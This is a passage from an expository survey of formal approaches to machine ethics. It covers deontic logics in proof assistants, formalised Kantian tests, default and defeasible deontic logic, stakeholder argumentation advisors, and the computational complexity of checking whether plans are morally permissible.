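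The example also makes little use of Horty's theory, because the grades are only labels in the formulas and aren't connected to the values of histories. If we used them as values, continuing life support would dominate ending it whatever R2 did, and giving the drug would dominate delaying it whatever R1 did. The logic would then produce the duties in O* without any code, and J would be false. The four queries help people choose a code, which is useful, but none of them tests whether a robot's next action is permitted.

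Arkoudas and Bringsjord had implemented the logic in 2005 in Athena, a proof system that Arkoudas wrote. They encoded its rules of proof in a natural-deduction style, where a reasoner makes a supposition, derives something from it and then discharges it. They chose this style because people can follow such proofs, while the output of many automated provers is nearly unreadable. For readers without Athena, Bringsjord and colleagues describe a version for any ordinary first-order prover, which turns statements into names:

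```
O-star ==> T(o(r1, n(term)))
```

Here n(term) names the statement that life support does not end, o(r1, ...) names R1's duty to see to it, and T means that the named statement is a theorem. The user has to supply the rules of the deontic logic as further axioms about T.

### Obligation as a function on worlds

A team that encodes rules of proof this way has to write a new set for each logic it wants to try. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that instead encodes what the operators mean. It uses higher-order logic, in which functions can take other functions as inputs. A statement becomes a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false, and an obligation operator turns such functions into new ones.

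For the ranking of worlds described in the previous section, a single formula is enough:

```
O(q | p)  =  λw. ∀v ((p(v) ∧ ∀u (p(u) → v ≥ u)) → q(v))
```

The symbol λw introduces a function of the world w, ∀v means "for every world v", and v ≥ u means that v is at least as good as u. The part before the last arrow picks out the best p-worlds, and the rest requires q to be true in them. Since w doesn't appear again after λw, a conditional duty holds in every world or in none.

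This is the central definition of system E, a logic based on the work of Lennart Åqvist. The logic takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. The user types deontic formulas, and Isabelle expands the definitions and sends the result to several automated provers. Another program, Nitpick, looks for a countermodel, a small set of worlds in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

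Benzmüller and colleagues illustrate both kinds of answer, a proof and a countermodel, with this rule: if q is obligatory given p, and r is permitted given p, then q is obligatory given p and r together. For example, if a nurse ought to record any dose she gives, and may give one in the evening, she ought to record an evening dose. Isabelle proves the rule assuming that the relation "at least as good as" is transitive. The rule does not in turn require transitivity, since Nitpick finds a countermodel in which the rule holds but the relation is not transitive.

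They also test system E on the data-protection case, where standard deontic logic again yields an absurd duty, this time to kill Mary. In system E, Nitpick finds a model of all the premises, which shows that they are consistent, and a countermodel, which shows that the duty to kill Mary does not follow from them. The automated provers also look for a contradiction but run out of time, which alone would show little, since a longer search might have found one.

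These queries do not cover the question a company would care about most, which is whether it ought to erase data it has processed unlawfully. System E's answer depends on the condition. Given only that the data are protected, it yields a duty to keep them, because in the best worlds where the data are protected, the company processes them lawfully and ought to keep them. It yields a duty to erase them when the condition also includes the unlawful processing. A machine that omitted its own breach from the condition would therefore produce a valid proof that it ought to keep data it should erase.

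Countermodel searches in Isabelle also fail for logics that require infinite models, because its model finders search only finite ones. A student who embedded such a logic, one of agency and time related to Horty's, got no response from the model finder on similar examples.

### Checking the moral system itself

People can also use these tools on a moral theory before giving it to a robot. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalised an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive rights from the fact of acting for a purpose. He argued that if I act for a purpose, I regard it as good. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose, so I must regard these as necessary goods. I must therefore claim a right to them, and so must every other agent who acts for purposes.

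Isabelle verified a formal version of the whole argument, and the provers helped find and fix some minor faults in it. Many philosophers dispute the step from needing something to having a right to it. The formal version makes this step with explicit axioms about goodness and need, so critics can say which axiom they reject instead of arguing about whether the conclusion follows. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023) similarly uses system E to assess an argument in population ethics.

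The Dutch philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst went further in 2011 and sketched a robot that evaluates its own system of moral reasoning. He started from the principles of Ernst Mally's failed logic of 1926. Lokhorst's robot keeps the principles but replaces the logic underneath them. It tries seven logics in turn, using a prover and two countermodel generators, and accepts a logic only if it passes four tests:

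- "If p, then p is obligatory" must be invalid.
- "If p is obligatory, then p" must be invalid.
- "If p or q is obligatory, then p is obligatory or q is obligatory" must be invalid.
- "If p is obligatory, then not-p is not obligatory" must be provable.

Only one logic passed, a relevance logic called KR. Relevance logics require some connection between the two sides of an "if ... then". For one of the rejected logics, the prover took several hours and produced derivations of about a hundred lines.

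The winner, KR, is an odd choice for a robot because it consists of R, another of the seven candidates, plus the axiom that a contradiction implies everything. A robot using KR could therefore derive any conclusion from conflicting premises. R avoids this problem, but the robot rejected it because it failed the fourth test. R passed the other three, and none of the four covers conflicting premises. People still have to come up with the right standards for Lokhorst's robot to apply.

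### Kant's test as a proof

Most of the systems so far need a list of moral rules. Immanuel Kant proposed a test that might replace the list. It allows you to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this for that purpose". In 2006, Thomas Powers discussed the prospects for a machine based on Kant's ethics in the same issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* as the Rensselaer proposal.

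Two later versions use what philosophers call the practical reading of the test. A maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way. According to Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Singh formalised this reading in 2022 with Carmo and Jones's logic and tested it in Isabelle. Olson's own system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, adds an explicit account of causes and of the will. Its main rules are:

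- Nobody wills both p and not-p.
- If p implies q, whoever wills p wills q.
- Acting for a purpose implies that the action causes the purpose.
- Anyone who wills anything is alive.

The system tests a maxim by assuming that an agent, Karli, wills both the maxim and its universal version. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. Olson gives three proofs by hand.

| Karli's maxim | Background facts | The contradiction |
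|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to repay money, to pay for travel | someone else wants travel money; people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones | her promise does and does not get her the money |
| Murder a rival candidate, to get a job and keep it securely | someone else wants the job; murder doesn't secure it if another person murders you | the murder does and does not secure the job |
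| Never help anyone, to have time for leisure | everyone wants leisure; nobody stays alive without some help | she wills that she is alive and that she is not |

None of the background facts is a moral rule, which is attractive. The system's result also depends on the agent's purpose. Olson contrasts the murder with a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life. Surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did the same, so the maxim passes without anyone having to list surgery as an exception to a rule against harm.

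But the proof about promises doesn't need Kant's test. Its second background fact implies that one false promise destroys everyone's trust. Karli's maxim already includes a false promise, so the contradiction follows without universalizing the maxim. If there were one liar anywhere in the world, the same rules would forbid even an honest promise to repay, because nobody would believe it. Olson acknowledges Powers's point that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most", which should help with this case.

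The rule about implication causes a deeper problem. The proofs apply it to implications that depend on particular facts, such as that another person wants travel money. Suppose another fact is that Karli has no money:

1. Karli has no money.
2. "If Karli has money, she has no money" is true, because its first part is false.
3. If she wills to have money, she wills to have none, by the rule about implication.
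4. Nobody wills both, so she doesn't will to have money.

So in this logic nobody can want what they know they lack. A fix would have to limit which implications the rule can use but leave enough for the three proofs.

Olson also derives that Karli must help someone. But duties in this logic always include a purpose, and the duty derived here is to help someone *in order to have time for leisure*. This is a strange motive for helping people, and very different from Kant's own view of duty.

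A system like this also needs somebody to describe each action properly. As Olson notes, Karli could describe the murder as destroying a collection of cells, and the maxim might pass. Choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment, so the rules reduce the moral knowledge people have to supply but don't remove the need for it.

### When no proof arrives

Olson's test treats a maxim as permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from it. Missing facts therefore make more actions permissible. If we delete the fact about when people believe promises, the proof against Karli's false promise fails and the test permits it. Olson adds a cautious default that a maxim is impermissible unless it is provably permissible, but this doesn't help, because the test requires only the absence of a contradiction for permission.

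The hospital example shows the difference in deontic logic between "not provably forbidden" and "provably permitted". Code O contains no duties for R1, so the prover can't derive either that ending life support is forbidden or that it is permitted. R1 may therefore kill its patient if it is allowed to do anything not provably forbidden, but not if it needs a proof of permission. The second rule is safer, which is presumably why Bringsjord and colleagues chose it.

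The stricter rule is a problem under code O because R1 can't prove that it may *continue* life support either. Nothing in the code excludes a duty to end it. A code made up only of prohibitions proves very few permissions, because a proof can't use the absence of a rule as a premise. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore want the code to classify every relevant medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory. Classifying them all takes a lot of work, and a large code is more likely to contain a contradiction. A contradiction would make *every* action provably permitted, by the principle of explosion, so the robot first needs to check that the code is consistent, preferably with a model finder.

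When the prover reaches no verdict, Bringsjord and colleagues would have the robot suspend its behaviour and consult people. Knowing why the prover reached no verdict would help those people.

| Result of the search | What it means | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the action is permitted | the code allows it | the robot may act |
| Proof that the action is forbidden | the code rules it out | the robot refrains |
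| Countermodels to both | the code leaves the question open | people make a moral decision and extend the code |
| No result in time | nobody knows yet | the robot uses a fallback while the search continues |

More computing time can change only the last result. If both statements have countermodels, R1 will have no answer however long the prover runs.

The time allowed for a proof can also decide the verdict. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) simulates an AI that can lock guns. In the first simulation, the AI proves that a gunman's shot is forbidden, fails to prove that the doctrine of double effect overrides the prohibition, and locks his gun. In the second, a police officer needs to shoot the gunman to save four colleagues, and the AI proves that it must not lock the officer's gun. On a laptop, the proof about the gunman took less than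 one second and the proof about the officer took three seconds. If the AI locked every gun unless it found an override within one second, it would lock the officer's gun too.

Suspending all behaviour is no safer in general, because doing nothing can also kill. Programmers could instead choose a fallback for each situation and prove in advance that it is permissible. A robot in charge of a ventilator should probably keep it running and call a nurse. A robot giving a patient morphine should stop the drug if her breathing slows, and then call a nurse.

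## What should a machine conclude when its duties conflict?

A robot that acts only on proofs needs consistent moral rules, but the rules people live by often conflict. For example, Ann has promised to meet Ben at noon, and on the way she finds an injured child. If she helps the child, she will miss Ben. What a machine should conclude about her duties depends partly on why the rules conflict.

The promise rule may have an exception. If Ben has called to release Ann from her promise, her only remaining duty is to the child, and she owes Ben nothing. Or both duties may be in force, in which case Ann owes Ben an explanation even if she is right to stay with the child. The rules may also come from different people. If Ann is in a self-driving car and has told it to reach Ben by noon, but the law requires it to stop for injured people, the car has to decide whose rule to follow. A machine that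 treated every conflict as an exception would never explain itself to Ben, even when it owed him an explanation.

### Two acceptable sets of conclusions

Default logic, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons as Defaults* credits to Raymond Reiter, adds default rules to ordinary first-order logic. A default rule lets a reasoner draw a conclusion if the rule's condition holds and the conclusion is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts. Ann's case needs two:

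1. If Ann has promised to meet Ben, conclude that she meets him.
2. If a child is injured, conclude that she rescues the child.

The facts are that Ann promised to meet Ben, that the child is injured and that she can't both meet Ben and rescue the child. If we apply rule 1 first, Ann meets Ben and so doesn't rescue the child, which blocks rule 2. If we apply rule 2 first, she rescues the child and doesn't meet Ben. Each result is an extension, a set of conclusions that the remaining rules can't add to. The extensions describe what Ann does if she follows as many rules as she can, so we can read them as accounts of her duties.

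A cautious reasoner accepts only what all the extensions share, which here is the facts plus "Ann meets Ben or rescues the child". This rules out doing neither but, like the duty to mail the letter or burn it, allows the worse option. A bold reasoner adopts one extension and so gets a definite instruction, but the logic provides no reason to prefer either extension. Two identical robots in the same situation could therefore act differently, one rescuing the child and the other walking past.

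### Horty on dilemmas

In 1973 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that standard deontic logic was wrong to treat moral dilemmas as impossible, and he sketched an alternative. Horty showed in 1994 that default logic can express this alternative. On this account, something is obligatory if it belongs to at least one extension. Ann therefore ought to meet Ben and ought to rescue the child, but she has no duty to do both, because no extension contains both. The proof that one conflict makes everything obligatory then fails, because its first step combines the two duties into one.

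Duties that don't conflict can still combine. Suppose Ann ought either to be with Ben or to phone him, and also ought not to leave the child. A single extension contains both duties, so it follows that she ought to phone him. A logic without the combination rule couldn't derive this.

However, the account also implies that Ann *ought not* to rescue the child, although neither of the original rules forbids it. The extension in which she meets Ben contains "Ann does not rescue the child", because she can't do both. Horty also considered the cautious version, in which a duty must belong to every extension. That removes the unwanted prohibition but also the dilemma, since Ann then has only a duty to do one thing or the other.

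*Two approaches to the formalisation of defeasible deontic reasoning* contrasts Horty's method with one that keeps the standard deontic principles and adds them to default logic. Ann's rules would then yield O(meet) and, since rescuing the child means missing Ben, O(not-meet). The consistency axiom keeps these out of the same extension, so the reasoner has two rival views of Ann's duties, neither of which contains a dilemma. A reviewer found it odd to keep the axiom in a system designed to analyse dilemmas. Keeping it makes sense if conflicts only reflect a reasoner's uncertainty, but not if Ann really has both duties.

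### Ranking the rules

Most people would rank the duty to rescue above the promise. If the reasoner applies the higher rule first, only the extension with the rescue remains. But even a complete ranking doesn't always determine the answer, as Horty shows with an example about a soldier. A captain has ordered him to turn on the heating in winter. A major, who outranks the captain, has ordered him to keep the window shut in winter. A colonel, who outranks them both, has ordered him to open the window whenever the heating is on.

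Suppose the soldier always follows the highest order that currently applies. He shuts the window for the major, since the colonel's order doesn't apply yet, but then disobeys the colonel by turning on the heating for the captain. If he looks ahead, he can either turn on the heating and open the window, which disobeys only the major, or leave the heating off and the window shut, which disobeys only the captain. All three answers rank the orders the same way. Horty defends the second, but someone who thinks a soldier should break the least important order will prefer the third.

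A designer also needs a source for the ranking. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) mentions three familiar ones: the authority that issued a norm, the date it was issued and how specific it is. These work quite well for statutes, but they don't help Ann much, because nobody issued her moral duties and the duty to rescue is no more specific than the duty to keep promises.

Defeasible deontic logic, which Guido Governatori and others developed from the philosopher Donald Nute's defeasible logic, makes the ranking part of each proof. A defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. In Ann's case:

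```
r1: promised      =>  O(meet)
r2: child_injured =>  O(not-meet)
r2 is stronger than r1
```

A duty follows if at least one applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule against it is weaker than some applicable rule for it. Ann therefore ought not to meet Ben. Without the third line, neither duty follows. If an ambulance arrives, the further rule "promised and ambulance_there => O(meet)" can restore the duty to meet Ben only if the programmer ranks that rule above r2.

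The logic also has defeaters, rules that can block a conclusion but can't support one. For example, "Ben has released Ann" blocks her duty to meet him without giving her a duty to stay away. Defeaters therefore separate exceptions like this from competing duties.

It is worse at representing what Ann owes Ben afterwards. Governatori and Antonino Rotolo added rules of the form "meet him, or failing that, apologise". The second part applies only if the first duty was in force and she broke it. Ann therefore has to apologise if she forgets the meeting, but not if she stays with the child, because r2 then defeats r1 and the duty to meet Ben never follows. A programmer who thinks Ann should at least ring Ben has to write another rule for missed appointments.

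### Norms that are neither true nor false

"Stop for injured people" is not obviously the kind of sentence that can be true or false. People can adopt it, obey it or repeal it. In 2000 David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took this seriously in input/output logic, which treats a norm as a pair consisting of a condition and a duty. In its simplest form, the logic works in three steps:

1. Take the facts and everything that follows from them.
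2. Collect the duty from every norm whose condition is among these.
3. Take everything that follows from the collected duties.

Facts don't enter the output, so the child's injury never becomes obligatory. Ann's two norms produce the duties to meet Ben and to rescue the child. To handle the conflict, the reasoner adds the constraint that she can't do both and finds the largest sets of norms whose output is compatible with it. There are two such sets, each containing one of the norms. The reasoner must again choose between a bold and a cautious reading, so the new view of norms doesn't settle the conflict.

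It helps more with broken duties. Suppose Ann has missed a meeting she had a duty to attend, and a second norm requires her to apologise if she misses it. Using the facts as the constraint, the reasoner drops the norm about attending and keeps the one about apologising. The unconstrained output still includes attending the meeting, so a machine can compare the two outputs and identify the duty she broke.

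Designers also have to choose which inferences from the norms to allow. Suppose one rule bans radios in the park, another bans them in the classroom, and a robot knows only that it is in one of the two places. Some versions of the logic reason by cases and derive a ban. Liao and colleagues derive duties from norms in a similar way but leave out reasoning by cases because it increases the computation. Their machine could therefore turn on the radio even though radios are banned in both places.

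### Lying to a murderer

In 1797 the political writer Benjamin Constant argued that you need not tell the truth to a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether your friend is inside, because we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. Kant replied that lying would be wrong even then. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, one of the researchers behind the causal account of double effect, modelled the ethics of lying in answer set programming. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), he formalised Constant's objection, Kant's categorical imperative and a set of Aristotelian rules.

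Constant's position fits naturally into a rule with default negation. A simplified version is:

```
must_tell_truth(P) if asks(P), not no_right_to_truth(P).
no_right_to_truth(P) if plans_murder(P).
```

If we delete the second condition of the first rule, we get something like Kant's answer, since the murderer's plans no longer matter. The Aristotelian approach treats lying as bad but lets the agent choose the lesser evil, so the program has to rank betraying a friend to a murderer as worse than lying.

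Each theory handles priority differently. Kant puts truthfulness before everything else. The Aristotelian version ranks outcomes, so a programmer who ranked lying as the worse outcome would get the opposite verdict. Constant avoids a ranking, but someone has to decide who has no right to the truth. Default negation treats a murder plan as nonexistent unless it is proved, so his rule also requires a truthful answer to a stranger with an axe.

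### When the rules come from different people

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) proposed a moral advisor for machines with several stakeholders, such as the owner, the manufacturer and the law. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, and the advisor builds arguments from them. One argument can defeat another, for example if the two support incompatible duties. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't defeat each other and if it defeats every outside argument that defeats one of them. For Ann's car, the arguments for driving on and for stopping defeat each other, so they again fall into two separate acceptable sets.

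The 2018 example is a house that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The law requires the house to call the police. The family's norms support telling the parents but not the police, and the manufacturer doesn't want to report its customers unless the law requires it. To decide what the house should do, Liao and colleagues assume a complete ranking of six values: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and health.

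They also need a way to compare sets of values. On a "democratic" comparison, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it has one that ranks as high or higher. Only the arguments for calling the police include legality, so the house makes the call. On an "elitist" comparison, roughly, the lowest values count, and the two sides tie because both include health. The same ranking of values can therefore lead the house to call the police or leave it undecided, depending on the comparison used.

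Another problem with the democratic comparison is that any set that includes legality beats any set that doesn't, because legality ranks highest. Yet Liao and colleagues say they don't want an advisor that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image.

*The Jiminy Advisor* drops the fixed ranking because people may not agree on one. Its main example is a smart speaker that records evidence of a grave danger to the public. The advisor can look for agreement at four levels.

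| Level | What the advisor considers | Duties in each acceptable set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | each stakeholder separately | obey the law (law); collect data without permission (manufacturer); protect privacy (user) |
| 2 | everyone's arguments together | collect data and report the danger; *or* protect privacy |
| 3 | everyone's norms together | obey the law, follow data-protection rules and report; *or* collect data and report; *or* follow data-protection rules and protect privacy |
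| 4 | the norms plus priorities between stakeholders | obey the law, follow data-protection rules and report |

At level 3, norms from different parties can combine into new arguments. Under the manufacturer's norms, registration in Norway counts as doing business there, and under the law's norms, companies that do business there must follow data-protection rules. Neither set of norms produces this duty alone. In this case, combining them makes the disagreement worse because it leaves three options instead of two. In a variant where the law instead permits the speaker not to protect privacy, level 3 resolves the disagreement completely.

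The priorities at level 4 depend on the situation. The law outranks the user if there is a danger to the public, and otherwise the user outranks the law. This is a clear improvement on a single fixed order, but the verdict is still strange, because the speaker follows data-protection rules yet does not protect the user's privacy. This happens because Liao and colleagues specified in the example that protecting privacy conflicts with obeying the law but not with following data-protection rules.

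For sensitive applications, Liao and colleagues suggest that stakeholders might accept the first level at which no dilemma remains. Under that rule, Ann's car could drive past the child lying in the road. Suppose the law requires the car to stop at an accident, but only the manufacturer's norms state that a person lying in the road counts as an accident. At level 1, a duty to stop can't be derived from either the law or the manufacturer's norms. Nothing opposes Ann's norm to reach Ben by noon, so there is no dilemma and the car drives on. The duty to stop appears only at level 3.

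Someone also has to write the priorities between stakeholders. Liao and colleagues assume these are given and depend on the domain. They add a condition to prevent a stakeholder from using its own opinion to put itself first. For example, if the law outranks Ann only in an emergency, Ann can dispute the claim that a grazed knee is an emergency. But the condition helps only if someone has supplied a norm for disputing it, because an undisputed claim still activates the priority.

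The method's arguments make the decision easy to trace. The speaker reports the danger because the only argument against reporting was privacy, and the law overrides privacy when there is a danger. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) likewise suggests that argumentation may simplify explanations, because it conveys a notion of causality. But Dyoub and colleagues report that Marek Sergot compared a value-based argumentation model of a dilemma about diabetics with his own conditional rules, and thought that argumentation worked poorly and didn't scale.

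### Conflicting reports

Ann's car may also have to deal with conflicting reports about the facts. If one camera detects a child on the road and another detects a bag, no priority between promises and rescue will help until the car settles what to believe. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, propose an adjudicator that forms beliefs about what other agents believe. Its own belief in a statement can have four levels of strength:

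1. At least one other agent believes the statement.
2. It is also more reasonable to believe it than to suspend judgment.
3. It is also more reasonable to believe it than to believe its negation.
4. Every agent believes it.

Other things being equal, a belief is more reasonable if more agents hold it. In one example, a military squad is considering whether to destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, and the only open question is whether the action would do enough good.

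| Step | Report | Strength of the belief that it would not do enough good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | 3 |
| 2 | a faulty low-altitude drone reports that someone is both inside and not inside | 2 |
| 3 | a radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | 1 |
| 4 | the repaired drone identifies them as civilians with a car engine | 3 |

The adjudicator concludes that the squad may not destroy the building. The faulty drone's contradiction has little effect, because the adjudicator records it as the drone's belief and treats the drone as suspending judgment.

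The levels don't quite fit the definitions. At step 2, one agent believes the statement and one suspends judgment, so a strict count would give level 1. But the formal definition requires only that if anyone holds the rival view, someone holds this one, so a single believer could match ten opponents.

A more serious problem is that the two agents on the winning side contradict each other. The high-altitude drone concludes that the attack would achieve nothing because the building is empty, while the repaired drone concludes that it would kill the civilians inside. The adjudicator counts them as agreeing, although at least one of them must be wrong about the building.

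This weakens Bringsjord and colleagues' reply to an objection based on Arrow's impossibility theorem. Roughly, the theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person's ranking always prevails. Similar theorems apply to judgments about whether statements are true. Bringsjord and colleagues answer that their agents supply arguments as well as judgments, and that the adjudicator is a kind of "benevolent dictator". But the adjudicator is the method that combines the votes, not one of the voters, as Arrow's dictator is. The point about arguments is more promising, but in the hospital example the adjudicator only compares how many agents reach each conclusion. Bringsjord and colleagues had also implemented only part of the reasoning.

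Counting would be a poor guide for Ann's car in any case. If two cameras detect a bag and one detects a child, the car would follow the majority and drive on. But an injured child could die if the car drives past, whereas stopping for a bag wastes a minute. How much evidence the car should require therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be, and judging that again requires someone to set priorities.

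### Can anyone fix the priorities in advance?

Whether rescue should come before a promise depends on the details. Suppose the child has only grazed a knee, and Ann promised to bring Ben the insulin he needs by noon. Now she should keep her promise. No fixed ranking of the two rules is right in both situations.

A programmer could split the rules, separating serious injuries from minor ones and promises about medicine from promises about lunch. A ranking split finely enough to cover complete descriptions of situations could in principle be right in every case. But twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million descriptions, and someone would already need to know the right answer for each. The ranking would then be a list of those answers, and the logic would add nothing to it.

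As a compromise, priorities can be made conditional. Horty's 2012 book lets default rules have priorities as their conclusions, much as the fourth level of *The Jiminy Advisor* does. For Ann, rescue could outrank the promise if the injury is serious, and the promise could outrank rescue if keeping it protects a life. If the child is badly hurt and Ben needs his insulin, both conditions hold, so the priorities conflict and a further rule is needed to settle which prevails. Liao and colleagues accept that some dilemmas will survive all four levels. Their advisor could then leave the machine free to choose, or pass on the duties from as many extensions as can be combined without a dilemma.

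In a short summary of the same work, Liao, Pardo and colleagues write that a machine's stakeholders can change during its lifetime. This is their answer to the objection that if people have to identify the sensitive situations in advance, they could perhaps resolve them all before anyone uses the machine. When Ann sells her car, the new owner's norms can replace hers without anyone rewriting the law's norms. This is a good reason to keep each stakeholder's norms separate, but the priorities between them may need to change too.

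Other systems give each duty a weight. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx, an advisor for medical dilemmas that learns from examples which action takes precedence. It multiplies each duty's weight by how well an action satisfies that duty, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose rescue has weight 3 and keeping promises has weight 2. Helping with a grazed knee might satisfy the duty to rescue to degree 1, for a total of 3, while delivering insulin satisfies the duty to keep promises to degree 2, for a total of 4. Ann should therefore go to Ben. If the child is badly hurt and Ben only expects lunch, the degrees are reversed and she should stay.

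A sum like this accounts for differences of degree that a ranking of rules misses, and it gives an answer unless there is an exact tie. But the total for the chosen action doesn't record which duty Ann failed to meet, so a machine that used only the totals would have no reason to ring Ben.

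## How much computation does a moral verdict take?

Ann's car has to compute its verdict before it reaches the child. Adding up two weighted duties takes a computer almost no time, but most of the methods in the earlier sections search through possibilities, such as combinations of actions, possible worlds or proofs. The number of possibilities can grow so quickly with the size of the problem that a program that solves a trolley case in a second would need centuries for a problem a few times larger. The Rensselaer group's double-effect simulation took at most a few seconds per case, but its two cases were almost the same size, so these times don't show how running time grows with problem size.

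### Measuring difficulty

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, usually for the hardest inputs of each size. A method that compares every item in a list with every other takes roughly n² steps, or 10,000 for a hundred items. A method that tries every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, which for a hundred items is about 10³⁰. No computer will ever finish that. The main classes of yes-or-no problems are:

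- *P*: a computer can always find the answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n.
- *NP*: whenever the answer is yes, there is some evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. It may be hard to find a rota that suits every nurse in a hospital, but it is easy to check one.
- *co-NP*: the same holds whenever the answer is no. One flaw is enough to show that a plan isn't flawless.
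- *PSPACE*: the computer needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but it may need an exponential number of steps.
- *Undecidable*: no program gives the right answer for every input, however long it runs.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

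### What each formalism costs

| Question | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Is this set of facts a stable model? | polynomial |
| Does this program have a stable model? | NP-complete |
| Does this action belong to a most preferred model? | one level above NP, in general |
| Is this formula of standard deontic logic valid? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is this formula of first-order logic valid? | undecidable |

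A computer can quickly test whether a set of statements is a stable model by deleting some rules and applying the rest until nothing new appears. But a program with n statements has 2ⁿ candidate sets, and the solver may have to search many of them. These estimates are for programs without variables. A solver usually replaces variables with names first, and with a hundred names, a rule with three variables becomes a million rules.

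A pair of rules like those for a and b can generate each choice, so abducibles alone don't make the problem harder in this sense, but preferences do. To show that Hank's best option is to throw the switch, a program has to find a model in which he throws it and show that no other model is preferred to it. The second task is a co-NP problem inside an NP one. If the preference only minimises a number, such as the number of deaths, the program can instead solve a series of NP problems, each to decide whether some model has fewer than k deaths for a different k.

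*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) surveys the known results for modal logics. If a designer supplies a finite set of worlds, a computer can check a formula against it in linear time. Checking validity is harder because the formula must hold in every possible set of worlds. When operators are nested, a countermodel (a set of worlds in which the formula fails) can branch into exponentially many worlds, but a computer can explore one branch at a time and so needs little memory. Without nesting, as in von Wright's original system, the problem is easier and belongs to co-NP.

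Reasoning in more expressive logics takes more computation. Stenseke reports that checking validity takes exponential time if the language can express common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He also cites a proof that one fragment of the logic of seeing to it that something happens is undecidable, although Murakami's simplified version is decidable.

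Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that first-order validity is undecidable. A systematic prover will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever, and there is no general way to tell a long search from an endless one. This affects the Rensselaer calculus, which includes first-order logic, and any robot that must find a proof before acting.

### From four actions to twenty

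Finding the best plan can require a very large search even when a machine knows exactly what would result from every plan. Stenseke imagines an agent that has to find the best plan and may use each available action at most once. The agent has an oracle that gives the value of any plan's outcome in a single step.

If the order of the actions makes no difference, four actions give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 plans. If order matters, there are 4 plans with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with four, which makes 64. Order often does matter. Checking a patient's allergies before giving her a drug is very different from checking them afterwards. The same formulas give these figures for larger numbers of actions:

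| Available actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

If the agent checks a thousand plans a second, it needs less than three hours to check all the ordered plans it can form from ten actions, but about 200 million years for twenty actions.

The agent has to try every plan because it can't infer the value of one plan from the value of another. If the values of the separate actions added up, it could ask about each action once, twenty questions in all, and choose the actions with positive values. Most real problems probably lie between these two cases, and good planning programs use whatever structure they find.

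Stenseke concludes from this and many similar results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The conclusion rests partly on the unproved belief that NP-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time. The standard is also very high, since a perfect machine would have to find the best answer to every problem, however large, which people can't do either. Stenseke therefore suggests that a moral theory should not require an agent to solve problems beyond its resources.

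### Judging a plan

Sometimes a machine only has to judge a plan that a planner has proposed, not find the best one. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel worked out how much computation this takes for six moral principles in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019). They judge whole plans because a step that makes things worse now may be necessary for a larger benefit later.

In this model, a plan is a sequence of actions, and outside events such as the trolley's advance happen at fixed times. Bad actions and facts are assigned negative numbers, and good ones positive numbers. The value of an outcome is the sum of the numbers for all the facts in the final state.

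| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | linear |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable state is better than its final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | each harm in the final state would still be there whichever actions the agent skipped | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan would have avoided any of the harms in the final state | PSPACE-complete |
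| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in the final state is a means to a goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it has no bad actions, no bad goals, at least one good goal, no instrumental harm and a final state with a positive total | co-NP-complete |

Judging a plan by deontology takes little computation because the computer only has to read the number attached to each action in the plan. Utilitarianism takes much more because it requires comparing the plan with others that nobody has proposed. Lindner and colleagues' proof uses a plan with a single step. As an illustration, suppose a robot can give a patient a glass of water, which is worth 1. It could gain another 1 by opening a cabinet, but only after solving a planning puzzle. Under utilitarianism, giving the patient water and stopping there is permissible only if the puzzle has no solution. A quick method for judging this one-step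 plan would therefore also be a quick way to decide whether any planning puzzle has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

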